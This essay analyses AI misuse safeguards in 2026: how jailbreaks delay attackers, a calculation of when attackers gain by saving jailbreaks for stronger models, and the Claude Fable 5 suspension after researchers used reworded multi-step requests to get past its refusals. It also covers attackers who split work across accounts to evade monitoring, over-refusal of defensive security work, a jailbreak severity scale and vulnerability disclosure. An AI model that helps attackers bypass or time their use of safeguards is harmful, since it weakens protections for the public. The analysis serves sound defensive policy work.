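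Attackers can also save time by automating some of their work. On an intermediate version of the classifiers, nobody in Anthropic's bounty program found a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all the test questions, but experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools.

Many novices could never find such a method themselves and have to wait for someone to publish one. How long a safeguard delays them therefore depends on when a skilled attacker finds a method and shares it. A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break could delay that expert by a day and a novice by many months, or delay both very little if the expert publishes the method that evening.

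When a company fixes a published jailbreak, everyone who relied on it has to find another. Suppose that someone publishes a working jailbreak every eight weeks and the company fixes each one after a week. A novice with a single question waits seven weeks at most. A novice who needs help throughout a six-month laboratory project has access for only three or four of the 26 weeks. He can save answers while a jailbreak works, but he cannot ask about problems that have yet to arise. Novices seem to need many exchanges with a model. In the UK AI Security Institute's laboratory studies, those who interacted more with a model were more likely to succeed. Repeated repairs may therefore hinder building a weapon more than obtaining instructions for one.

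Inaccurate answers can also delay a novice, who may be unable to tell which parts are wrong. Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 and measured how well it answered difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one and to 32.3% under the other. But this protection may not last. Timm and colleagues cite newer research finding that the loss of accuracy disappears as models become more capable.

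The people that companies are trying to stop have also changed. When Anthropic introduced its biology safeguards in 2025, it worried that models could help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. By 2026, it thought that its model Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, who can employ experts for months. A barrier that takes an expert days or weeks to break delays these attackers much less than it delays a novice waiting for a published jailbreak.

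### Attackers who save a jailbreak

WDBO, a Florida radio station, reported in September 2026 that Anthropic had found unnamed actors seeking its models' help with research that could have led to biological weapons. Attempts that a company catches are useful evidence of what some people want, but may be a poor guide to what the most skilled attackers can do.

*Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* explains why an attacker may prefer to keep a jailbreak secret and wait. Using it makes the company more likely to discover and fix it. A better model may come out in a few months, and the same jailbreak might get more valuable help from that model.

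The essay sets this out as a simple calculation. Let h be the jailbreak's half-life, the number of months after which it has an even chance of still working. Let t be the number of months in which the models' capabilities double. The essay assumes that each doubling adds the same amount to what the attacker can gain, so a jailbreak worth $100 today would be worth $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. If using it now has a value of 1, the expected value of waiting d months is:

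value of waiting = 2^(−d/h) × (1 + d/t)

The first factor is the chance that the jailbreak still works, and the second is how much more it is worth if it does. The value is highest when another month's wait would add as much through better models as it would lose through the risk of repair. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

best wait = h/ln 2 − t

If the result is negative, the attacker's best option is to use the jailbreak immediately. The essay sets t at 4.3 months, a doubling time based on measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tracks the length of tasks that AI models can complete. With a half-life of six months, the best wait is about 4.4 months.

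| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best wait | Chance it still works by then | Expected value, compared with using it now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | almost none | 99% | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 |

A company that finds and fixes jailbreaks faster gives attackers less reason to save them for later models. If it can cut the half-life of jailbreaks to three months, attackers do better to use the ones they have on today's weaker models than to wait. The company would then probably see more attacks, even though its safeguards had improved. If repairs became slower, attacks might become rarer for a while as skilled attackers held back.

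The exact waiting times depend heavily on the assumption that value grows steadily. If a jailbreak's value doubled every time capabilities did, an attacker with a half-life of six months would do best to keep waiting indefinitely. An attacker who wants help with one particular weapon has little use for a model that is not yet good enough, and gains little by waiting once one is. The calculation also leaves out impatience and the chance that an attacker could use a jailbreak sparingly now without revealing it.

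A company that sees few successful attacks cannot tell whether its safeguards are working or whether the people able to defeat them are waiting to do so. Paid testing is better evidence, because testers are paid to reveal what they find. It will still miss some jailbreaks, since someone who expects to gain more by keeping a jailbreak secret until the next model comes out is unlikely to give it up for a $15,000 bounty.

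## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it said people would probably find ways past the model's safeguards. Three days later, the US government restricted the model because someone had bypassed them. Fable 5 then stayed offline worldwide for nearly three weeks while Anthropic, officials and security experts argued over how much a single bypass should count against the safeguards.

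### Nineteen days offline

Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small group of partners for defensive work on software security. Anthropic considered Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts, and relied on Fable 5's safeguards to keep that ability from anyone outside the group. Before the launch, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private organizations helped Anthropic attack those safeguards for thousands of hours in total. They found no universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*.

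Researchers at Amazon then reported a way around part of the safeguards. Anthropic showed their paper to Katie Moussouris, who heads a company that helps organizations handle reports of software flaws. Moussouris writes in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers tested three Claude models on open-source code with publicly known vulnerabilities and on new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. Fable 5 refused a direct request to look for security problems, but the researchers got it to do related work by using different requests and several manual steps. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the model identified a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one.

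On the afternoon of Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required a license for any export or transfer of either model, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

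On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, citing an evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the models. Fable 5 came back the next day with a new classifier.

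### Anthropic's defense

Anthropic had argued from the start that probably no company can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. It expected that people would find narrow jailbreaks, which unlock one particular behavior, and that someone would eventually find a universal one. It aimed to make universal jailbreaks very expensive to produce and to catch successful attacks quickly through monitoring. FAR.AI's July tests, published in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, gave some evidence that universal jailbreaks were expensive to produce, though the tests came after the repair.

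After the order, Anthropic added that this particular bypass had given attackers nothing new. It found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also tested eight other models on the one exploit demonstration, and all of them, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce it. If so, attackers could already get this kind of help from other models when Fable 5 came out, and neither blocking it in Fable 5 nor bypassing the block changed how long they were delayed.

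That comparison would not have helped Anthropic if the researchers had extracted a capability that only Mythos 5 had. The company would then have had to show that its monitoring could find and stop an attacker who used the same method. The Amazon report did not test whether it could.

Anthropic also objected to the standard the government seemed to be applying. It wrote that if a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model, that standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

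### The government's reasons

According to Anthropic, the letter did not explain the security concern in detail, so this account of the government's reasons relies on press reports and short official statements. An administration official told Axios that another company's claim to have jailbroken Mythos had alarmed officials, and that Anthropic had earlier declined to pause the release, according to RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026). The reasoning, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, was that if researchers in the United States could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too.

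This argument is stronger than the modest finding suggests. Only the safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic had chosen to hold back. Despite thousands of hours of testing, a bypass was found within days of release, and an official could reasonably expect worse ones to follow. The Amazon researchers had also used known and planted flaws, so other models' success on them doesn't show what the method would have produced on harder code, where Fable 5 should have an advantage. Anthropic said that the method exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its published comparison covered only the vulnerabilities in the report.

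But the order was badly matched to that worry. It restricted users by nationality, so if Anthropic had been able to check passports, an American criminal could have kept using the bypass. The order also applied to all foreign nationals, whereas one of the rules that Commerce cited covers military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia and China, as an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog points out. According to a person close to the company quoted by the Miami Herald, the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release. That is hard to reconcile with the official's account of a request to pause, unless different parts of the government wanted different things.

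Most of the outside experts who commented sided with Anthropic. Kahn (2026) reported that Moussouris found the bypass easy to carry out but thought the model's value to defenders outweighed the risk. She argued that defenders find bugs, fix them and test the fixes every day, and that the researchers had only got the model to help with that work. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed the research and agreed with Anthropic's assessment, according to TechSpot. Dozens of security professionals, most of whom had not seen the paper, signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Senator Mark Warner, who accepts that some models may need export restrictions, asked whether the administration's hostility toward Anthropic had played a part. The Defense Department had labeled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year.

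The order was itself a delaying measure, and it deprived defenders of the model for 19 days. It did not delay anyone who wanted the routine bug-finding in the Amazon report, since other models offered it. If the jailbreak could have unlocked anything more dangerous, the order kept attackers from using it during those 19 days, while Anthropic and the government reviewed the evidence and tested a fix.

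### The safety margin

To see why Fable 5 refused work that weaker models do freely, it helps to know how Anthropic sets its classifiers. Anthropic sorts requests about cybersecurity into four categories:

- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power plant
- high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, which security professionals and criminals both do
- low-risk dual uses, which include finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find
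- benign uses, such as debugging and managing software updates.

Anthropic wants to stop the first two. Because a classifier makes mistakes near the boundary, the company sets it to also block a large share of low-risk requests and some benign ones, a zone it calls the safety margin. Someone who gets past the outer edge of the margin is still some way from the requests Anthropic wants to stop. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch, and said that the Amazon technique had reached only into the margin.

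The safety margin also means that honest users get refused. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* cites Anthropic's figure that the safeguards for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry together diverted fewer than 5% of sessions to a weaker model. Security workers ran into the safeguards far more often than that average implies. CyberScoop reports that on launch day, people in the field were joking online about basic defensive tasks the model wouldn't do.

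A wide margin also gives outsiders more harmless bypasses to find. Whenever a model does something its classifier normally blocks, the safeguard appears to have failed, even if what the model did was harmless. Anthropic had good reason to block more than it needed to, but doing so made it harder to persuade officials that a bypass was minor.

The new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also said that it flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but not how much more often. Moussouris had predicted that the behavior could not "meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defense. The 99% figure suggests she was too pessimistic about stopping this one technique, though it is little evidence about variations on it. She was right that the attempt would weaken the model for defense, and in a later essay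 she complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders." By Anthropic's own account, users now get more refusals so that Fable 5 will not do something that eight other models can do. The repair probably did more to get the model back online than to hinder attackers.

### Thirty days of records

Monitoring, the other half of Anthropic's defense, also had a drawback. Sophisticated attackers can spread a job over many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each exchange and then discards it may not detect the pattern. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all customer data for 30 days, overriding its agreements with some businesses not to keep any. It said it would not train models on the data and would log any human access to it.

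Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that many companies, especially in regulated industries, struggled to use a model on these terms. A bank that gives customer data to a new supplier may have to notify its clients and rewrite contracts. OpenAI added to the pressure in August when it began testing a system that it said could spot misuse across related conversations without retaining them, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

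In September, Anthropic announced a replacement. Customers can keep the records in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys, while Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse. The systems send warnings to the customer, whose staff review them. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* that the system entered public beta on November 24.

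This arrangement suits a company whose login details have been stolen, because its security team wants to know and can act. It helps less if the people reviewing the warnings are responsible for the misuse. Anthropic also let eligible customers return to having none of their data retained until the new system was ready. For those customers, it lacked the records it had called necessary for effective detection, even though it had seen attackers misuse business customers' stolen credentials. Either the risk from this group was small enough to accept for a few months, or the commercial cost of retention had become too high.

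### A scale for jailbreaks

The June dispute was hard to settle partly because the two sides had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. After the model's return, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one before.

The level depends on four scores, or axes.

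| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Effort needed to turn the technique into a working attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
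| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

The assessor adds up the scores to get a provisional level, which people can then raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak has exposed a critical new flaw in widely used software, or if the company has no quick way to repair the safeguard. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the result is CJS-0, however easy or well known the technique is.

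Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw disclosed in December 2021 in a widely used logging component. In all three versions of the example, a jailbreak gets a model to find the flaw. Two versions are set in December 2021, when no other tool can find it, so the jailbreak is serious. The third is set in the present, when every security scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak drops to CJS-0. A company still running the faulty software could suffer the same break-in as in 2021, but the attacker would no longer need the jailbreak.

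If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon finding would also score zero, or close to it.

### Compared with what?

Scoring a jailbreak against available tools is sound in principle, because a safeguard cannot delay access to something attackers already have. But deciding which tools count as available is hard. Suppose two companies release equally capable models in the same month, and someone jailbreaks both. Each company can say that attackers could get the same help from the other's model, so each jailbreak scores zero, even though attackers would have had help from neither model if both safeguards had held.

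One remedy is to count only what attackers can get without a jailbreak, whether from ordinary software, open-weight models or models whose makers allow the request. Anthropic's comparison in June met that condition, since the company said that other public models found the vulnerabilities without any bypass. But even with this rule, the least careful developer sets the baseline for everyone. Once one company freely offers a dangerous ability, jailbreaks that unlock it elsewhere matter less, so a low score for them is correct, but that doesn't excuse the company that moved the baseline. The same problem affects any argument from marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what is already available elsewhere.

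The baseline also changes over time, so scores need a date. A company that leaves a serious jailbreak open for six months should not get credit for the lower score at the end.

Much also depends on who does the scoring. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, has reported jailbreaks to many of the leading developers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he writes that, in his experience, the companies listen but dispute how severe the findings are and decide alone when to update their safeguards. The rule that nobody may lower a provisional level limits this somewhat. It does not help if the company has already scored capability gain at zero, which is the judgment Anthropic and the government disagreed on in June.

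The idea of a common scale has gained support since July. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compared the draft with CVSS, which the software industry has used to score vulnerabilities for about two decades. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, proposed its own CVSS-style rating system. It grades jailbreaks on capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

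Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, collaborate with the government on future releases and notify it of malicious activity, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that the White House announced a framework for evaluating leading models in August but decided not to publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether officials would accept a score of CJS-0 as a reason to leave a model online.

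## Keeping attack capabilities back while defenders repair

Twice in 2026, AI companies held back something attackers could have used, to give defenders time to make repairs first. In April, Anthropic let only selected organizations use a model that was exceptionally good at breaking into software. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in cryptography now in use, but did not publish their methods. In both cases the companies expected others to catch up, so the benefit of holding back depended on how much defenders repaired before then.

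### Project Glasswing

The April model was Claude Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash any machine running it. A 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw. Maintainers had patched both flaws by the time of the April 7 announcement.

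Anthropic expected other developers, perhaps less careful ones, to have similar models before long. To give defenders a head start, it made Mythos Preview available to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Anthropic wrote that defending the world's software might take years, while AI was likely to advance substantially within months, so by its own estimates the head start would be too short to finish the repairs.

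### How long the head start lasted

The head start ended when attackers could use a comparable model without anyone's permission. A rival's closed model would not necessarily have ended it, because the rival could restrict access too. *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) reports that OpenAI was already offering vetted defenders a model called GPT-5.4-Cyber by June. On September 1, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would get its strongest abilities at first (Axios, *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs*, 2026). It is unclear which closed model first matched Mythos Preview. Anthropic's own Fable 5 was available to the public from June, apart from the weeks when the export order took it offline, but its safeguards blocked most cybersecurity work.

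An open-weight model did end the head start. The Chinese company Zhipu AI, known abroad as Z.ai, released GLM-5.3 in August, according to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). Defenders had 116 to 146 days, or roughly four to five months, depending on the release date. Many of the launch partners had a few more weeks because they were using Mythos Preview before Anthropic announced it. Four to five months is near the low end of the usual lag between open and closed models.

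In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic judged that comparable models "have now arrived". *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) lists the results. GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known bug in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 56. On 100 tasks that required taking full control of a program, GLM-5.3 scored 4% and Mythos Preview 6%. Both gaps are small enough to be due to chance. GLM-5.2, the previous version, had scored zero on the second test. Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

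Anthropic competes with Z.ai and argues for caution about open models, so it stood to benefit from this finding. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had published its own assessment 12 days earlier, which ranked GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work. That ranking broadly supports the finding but does not show that GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview.

Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who opposes a ban on open models, pointed out on October 6 that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. This is weak evidence of safety, because attackers who run a model on their own computers leave no record with its maker, and investigators can take months to trace an attack. Still, attackers may have lacked other things they needed besides a good enough model, in which case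 defenders had more time than the release dates suggest.

### What defenders did with the time

Outsiders can measure only part of the repair work, because Microsoft or Cisco can fix a flaw in its own product without telling anyone. Anthropic does publish figures for the flaws it finds in open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (EconoTimes, 2026) and *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) give the totals for November 2.

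| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found by Anthropic's models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, across 680 projects | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |
| Marked fixed in Anthropic's public ledger | 217 |

VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, based its criticism on the last figure. It counted only 217 fixes against thousands of reports, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Patrick Garrity, a researcher, called this "a staggering failure" in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

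Cornelißen checked the criticism against Anthropic's dashboard and found that the figure of 217 leaves out many repairs. Maintainers had released fixes for 629 findings, though some of them had never replied to Anthropic's report. The larger number is the better measure, since a patch protects users whether or not the maintainer replied. Even so, about seven in eight of the reported flaws had no patch more than two months after GLM-5.3 came out.

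Many of those reports were probably recent. The ledger grew from 2,736 entries on September 8 to 7,349 on November 2, though the dates are rough because Anthropic updates it in batches. Maintainers may still fix many of these flaws, but reports that arrived in October came too late for them to use the head start.

Garrity also traced 442 entries in the public catalog of software flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. Garrity took this as a sign that Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. But we would also expect few exploited flaws if defenders had found and patched them first, so the low count doesn't prove that Anthropic exaggerated.

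Companies seem to have done better with software they control. Anthropic said it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). These issues may be much less serious than the open-source flaws, so the totals are not directly comparable. But a company can find, assess and fix a problem in its own systems, then install the fix, without waiting for anyone else. Fasano and colleagues credit Glasswing's defenders with finding more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, but that figure doesn't measure how many they repaired.

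### From a finding to an installed patch

A flaw remains useful to attackers until defenders have confirmed it and written, tested, released and installed a patch. AI has sped up finding flaws far more than confirming and fixing them.

People still do much of the checking. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) described human review as the bottleneck, with about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates reviewed. If findings are sent out without that review, maintainers have to do it themselves. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer program curl, wrote in May that after hours of checking, only one of five "confirmed" findings from Mythos remained, a low-severity flaw. Cornelißen also cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Maintainers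 who cannot trust the severity ratings have to read many reports to find the few urgent ones.

AI can also write patches, but not yet reliably enough to remove the next bottleneck. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write patches for six serious, complicated flaws. The models rarely produced a complete fix that kept the rest of the program working. They often blocked some ways of exploiting the flaw and missed others, or added a check that satisfied the tests without removing the cause. Newer models may do better, and simpler flaws are presumably easier to fix, but for now a skilled engineer has to check the patches.

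Installing a patch is slow for good reasons. Ee and Kraprayoon recall the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted airports in 2024. Administrators who want to avoid a repeat must test each patch, and a hospital or power company may have few moments when it can take a system offline. Anthropic's figures cover only the process up to the maintainer's patch, so they do not show how many machines have installed it.

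While this work goes on, keeping the flaw secret also delays attackers, but for less and less time. Between September 8 and November 2, the number of findings marked as duplicates in the ledger rose from 2 to 1,670. If two defenders can find the same flaw, an attacker can too, though a duplicate is not always bad news, because the other finder may have been a defender who got the flaw fixed.

Anthropic has responded by giving maintainers less time. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced that from January 2027, Anthropic will publish serious flaws 30 days after reporting them and other flaws after 45, instead of waiting 90 days. It argued that flaws can no longer stay private for months, as they once could. The shorter deadline pressures maintainers to patch sooner, but it puts users at risk if maintainers miss it. If a patch takes 60 days, publication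 on day 30 reveals the flaw to all attackers a month before users can fix it. Without publication, only attackers who had found the flaw independently could exploit it during that month. Anthropic will therefore agree on longer timelines for some software that is hard to update, including in critical infrastructure.

### Defenders left out

Ee and Kraprayoon, who study AI and security policy, support restricting access to gain time but argue that Glasswing, whose first members were mostly large US companies, left out many of the defenders who most needed help. Hospitals, utilities and port authorities tend to run old systems with small security teams, and they have been fairly safe partly because skilled attackers were scarce. Restricting a model also makes its developer's claims harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI favored giving more defenders access, with safeguards that varied by user.

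One reply is that a small group can protect a much larger one. When the Linux Foundation's developers fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including hospitals that don't know about Mythos. Ee and Kraprayoon themselves proposed in 2025 that AI developers start with organizations at the center of the software supply chain. This approach works well for shared software, but it doesn't help a water company whose controls run on a custom program or whose staff never install the update.

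Another reply is that most of the excluded organizations could not have done much with the model. A hospital needs people to supervise the model, tools suited to its own equipment and a safe place to test changes. Ee and Kraprayoon accept this, and want governments to fund the development of such tools and send engineers to install them. They point to a US program that is spending more than $40 million to find and patch vulnerabilities in hospitals. If they are right, wider access alone would have protected few hospitals, though it might have helped capable defenders outside the United States.

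Anthropic did widen access in October. It merged Glasswing into a program where security professionals can apply for one of three levels of access, and launched a free scanner for open-source projects. It also started a program with 11 firms to protect industrial systems, according to *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026). By then, anyone could download GLM-5.3. Defenders who joined in October got models newer than Mythos Preview, which may still give them an advantage over attackers using open models, but they had missed the original head start.

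### The undisclosed weaknesses in cryptography

On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies announced that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. Because the flaws are in the underlying mathematics and not in the code, users must switch to different algorithms.

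The replacements already exist. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has standardized post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers far more powerful than today's. It relies on different mathematics, and the companies said the weaknesses do not affect it. They also said the discoveries are unrelated to recent papers in which Anthropic examined some of the mathematics behind post-quantum algorithms.

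The companies did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. Neither they nor the government has revealed whether the discoveries break any algorithm outright or merely weaken the assumptions behind it (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*). According to *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. Those are the two main kinds of public-key cryptography, which computers use to agree on secret keys and prove their identity. According to *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026), other experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption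 but still recommended switching quickly.

Anthropic publishes some such findings. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on a proposed signature scheme and another on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher for encrypting data with a shared key. Neither attack affected any system in use, so secrecy would have protected nobody, and publication let other cryptographers learn from the work.

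The December secret may not last long. Two companies found weaknesses independently within months, and they acknowledged that "American labs are not the only research labs". Other researchers also learned from their announcement that there was something to find. But without it, few organizations would have hurried to replace cryptography they believed was sound. The companies did not name any algorithm, which gave attackers less information but left defenders unable to tell which systems to replace first.

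### Mosca's inequality

Migration takes years in many organizations, and messages sent in the meantime may need to stay secret for longer still. Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, gave a simple rule for judging whether there is enough time. Let x be the number of years the data must stay secret, y the number of years migration will take, and z the number of years until an adversary can use the attack. Some data will be exposed if:

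x + y > z

If messages must stay secret for x years and migration ends in year y, a message sent just before migration ends must stay secret until year x + y. If the attack becomes possible before then, an adversary who recorded the message can read it too early.

The rule also shows which messages are at risk. A message sent in year t is exposed if it uses the old cryptography (t < y) and must stay secret until after the attack arrives (t + x > z). The exposed messages are therefore those sent between year z − x and year y. If z − x is negative, that period began before today.

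Suppose an organization needs three years to migrate and the attack will be available in five. The table compares that case with one where secrecy about the method delays the attack by a year and one where the organization migrates a year faster.

| Data | Must stay secret for | Attack in year 5, migration in 3 years | Attack delayed to year 6 | Migration in 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time login codes | minutes | None exposed | None exposed | None exposed |
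| Contract terms | 3 years | Messages sent in the third year | None exposed | None exposed |
| Medical records | 25 years | Past 20 years and next 3 | Past 19 years and next 3 | Past 20 years and next 2 |

For the contracts, either improvement removes the problem. For the medical records, each protects one year's messages out of 23. Delaying the attack protects the oldest year's messages, which no longer need to be secret when it arrives, while faster migration protects the newest year's, because the organization sends them with the new cryptography.

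Neither protects a medical record that an adversary copied last year, because the hospital can re-encrypt only its own copy. That record must stay secret for another 24 years, so a year's delay means only that the adversary reads it in year 6 instead of year 5. The December advisory quoted by Tsai warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later. The NSA gave a similar warning about quantum computers in 2023, and said the consequences could be especially severe for information that must stay secret for a long time.

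Digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a piece of software, do not have this problem. An attacker who learns to forge an old kind of signature gains little once every system has stopped accepting that kind. Keeping the attack secret until migration ends would therefore protect signatures almost completely, but recorded messages could still be read later. Because the companies have not named the algorithms, outsiders can't tell which case applies.

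### The slowest step

In both cases, the slowest step of the repair limits how much an extra month of delay can help. For open-source software, that step comes after discovery. Between September 8 and November 2, Anthropic's models added 11,813 findings to its total, while the ledger recorded 15 more fixes, or about 8 a month. If the ledger captured only a third of the real fixes, as the gap between 217 and 629 suggests, the pace was about 24 a month. Another month of exclusive access would have added roughly that many repairs, even if the models had found flaws twice as fast. This count treats all flaws alike, though one patch to Linux may do more good than hundreds of patches to obscure programs.

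Anthropic's spending in April did not match this bottleneck well. It committed up to 25 times as much to credits for using the model as it donated to the open-source groups that would have to deal with the results. The credits could help people patch vulnerabilities as well as find them, but could not pay a volunteer to take a month off from another job.

In cryptography, replacement algorithms already exist. The slow work is finding every program and device that uses the old ones and changing them without cutting off anyone who has yet to switch. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that the NSA told operators of sensitive government networks to find and remove several unapproved encryption methods, including some widely used to secure websites. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that researchers expect attacks to improve, and that the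 episode has made the ability to swap algorithms quickly a better measure of readiness than confidence in any one algorithm. An organization that builds this ability now will need less time to migrate the next time an algorithm fails.

Anthropic and OpenAI moved the planned end of their own migration up from several years away to the first half of 2027, so priorities evidently account for some of the usual delay. Once they finish, keeping the method secret will do little more to protect their own new traffic. But a hospital whose supplier has stopped updating its equipment may need the method to stay secret for years longer.

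## Protecting model weights from theft

Anthropic could restrict Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations only as long as nobody else had its weights. Someone who stole them could have run the model on other computers without Anthropic's classifiers or monitoring, and Anthropic could not have cut off their access by closing an account.

### Why one theft is enough

After a jailbreak, a company can repair its classifier, and the attacker then has to find a new way past it. The company cannot repair or recall a stolen copy of the weights, so a single theft lets the thief query the model for years, train it to stop refusing requests and pass copies to others.

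Stealing a model is also far cheaper than building one. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organization RAND, cites estimates that training cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model costs less than half a cent for about 750 words. A thief would also need to know the model's architecture, or how its parts fit together, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

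One advantage for defenders is the size of the weights. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture, but the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. Many people need to use the weights, but few need to read or copy the whole file.

### RAND's five levels

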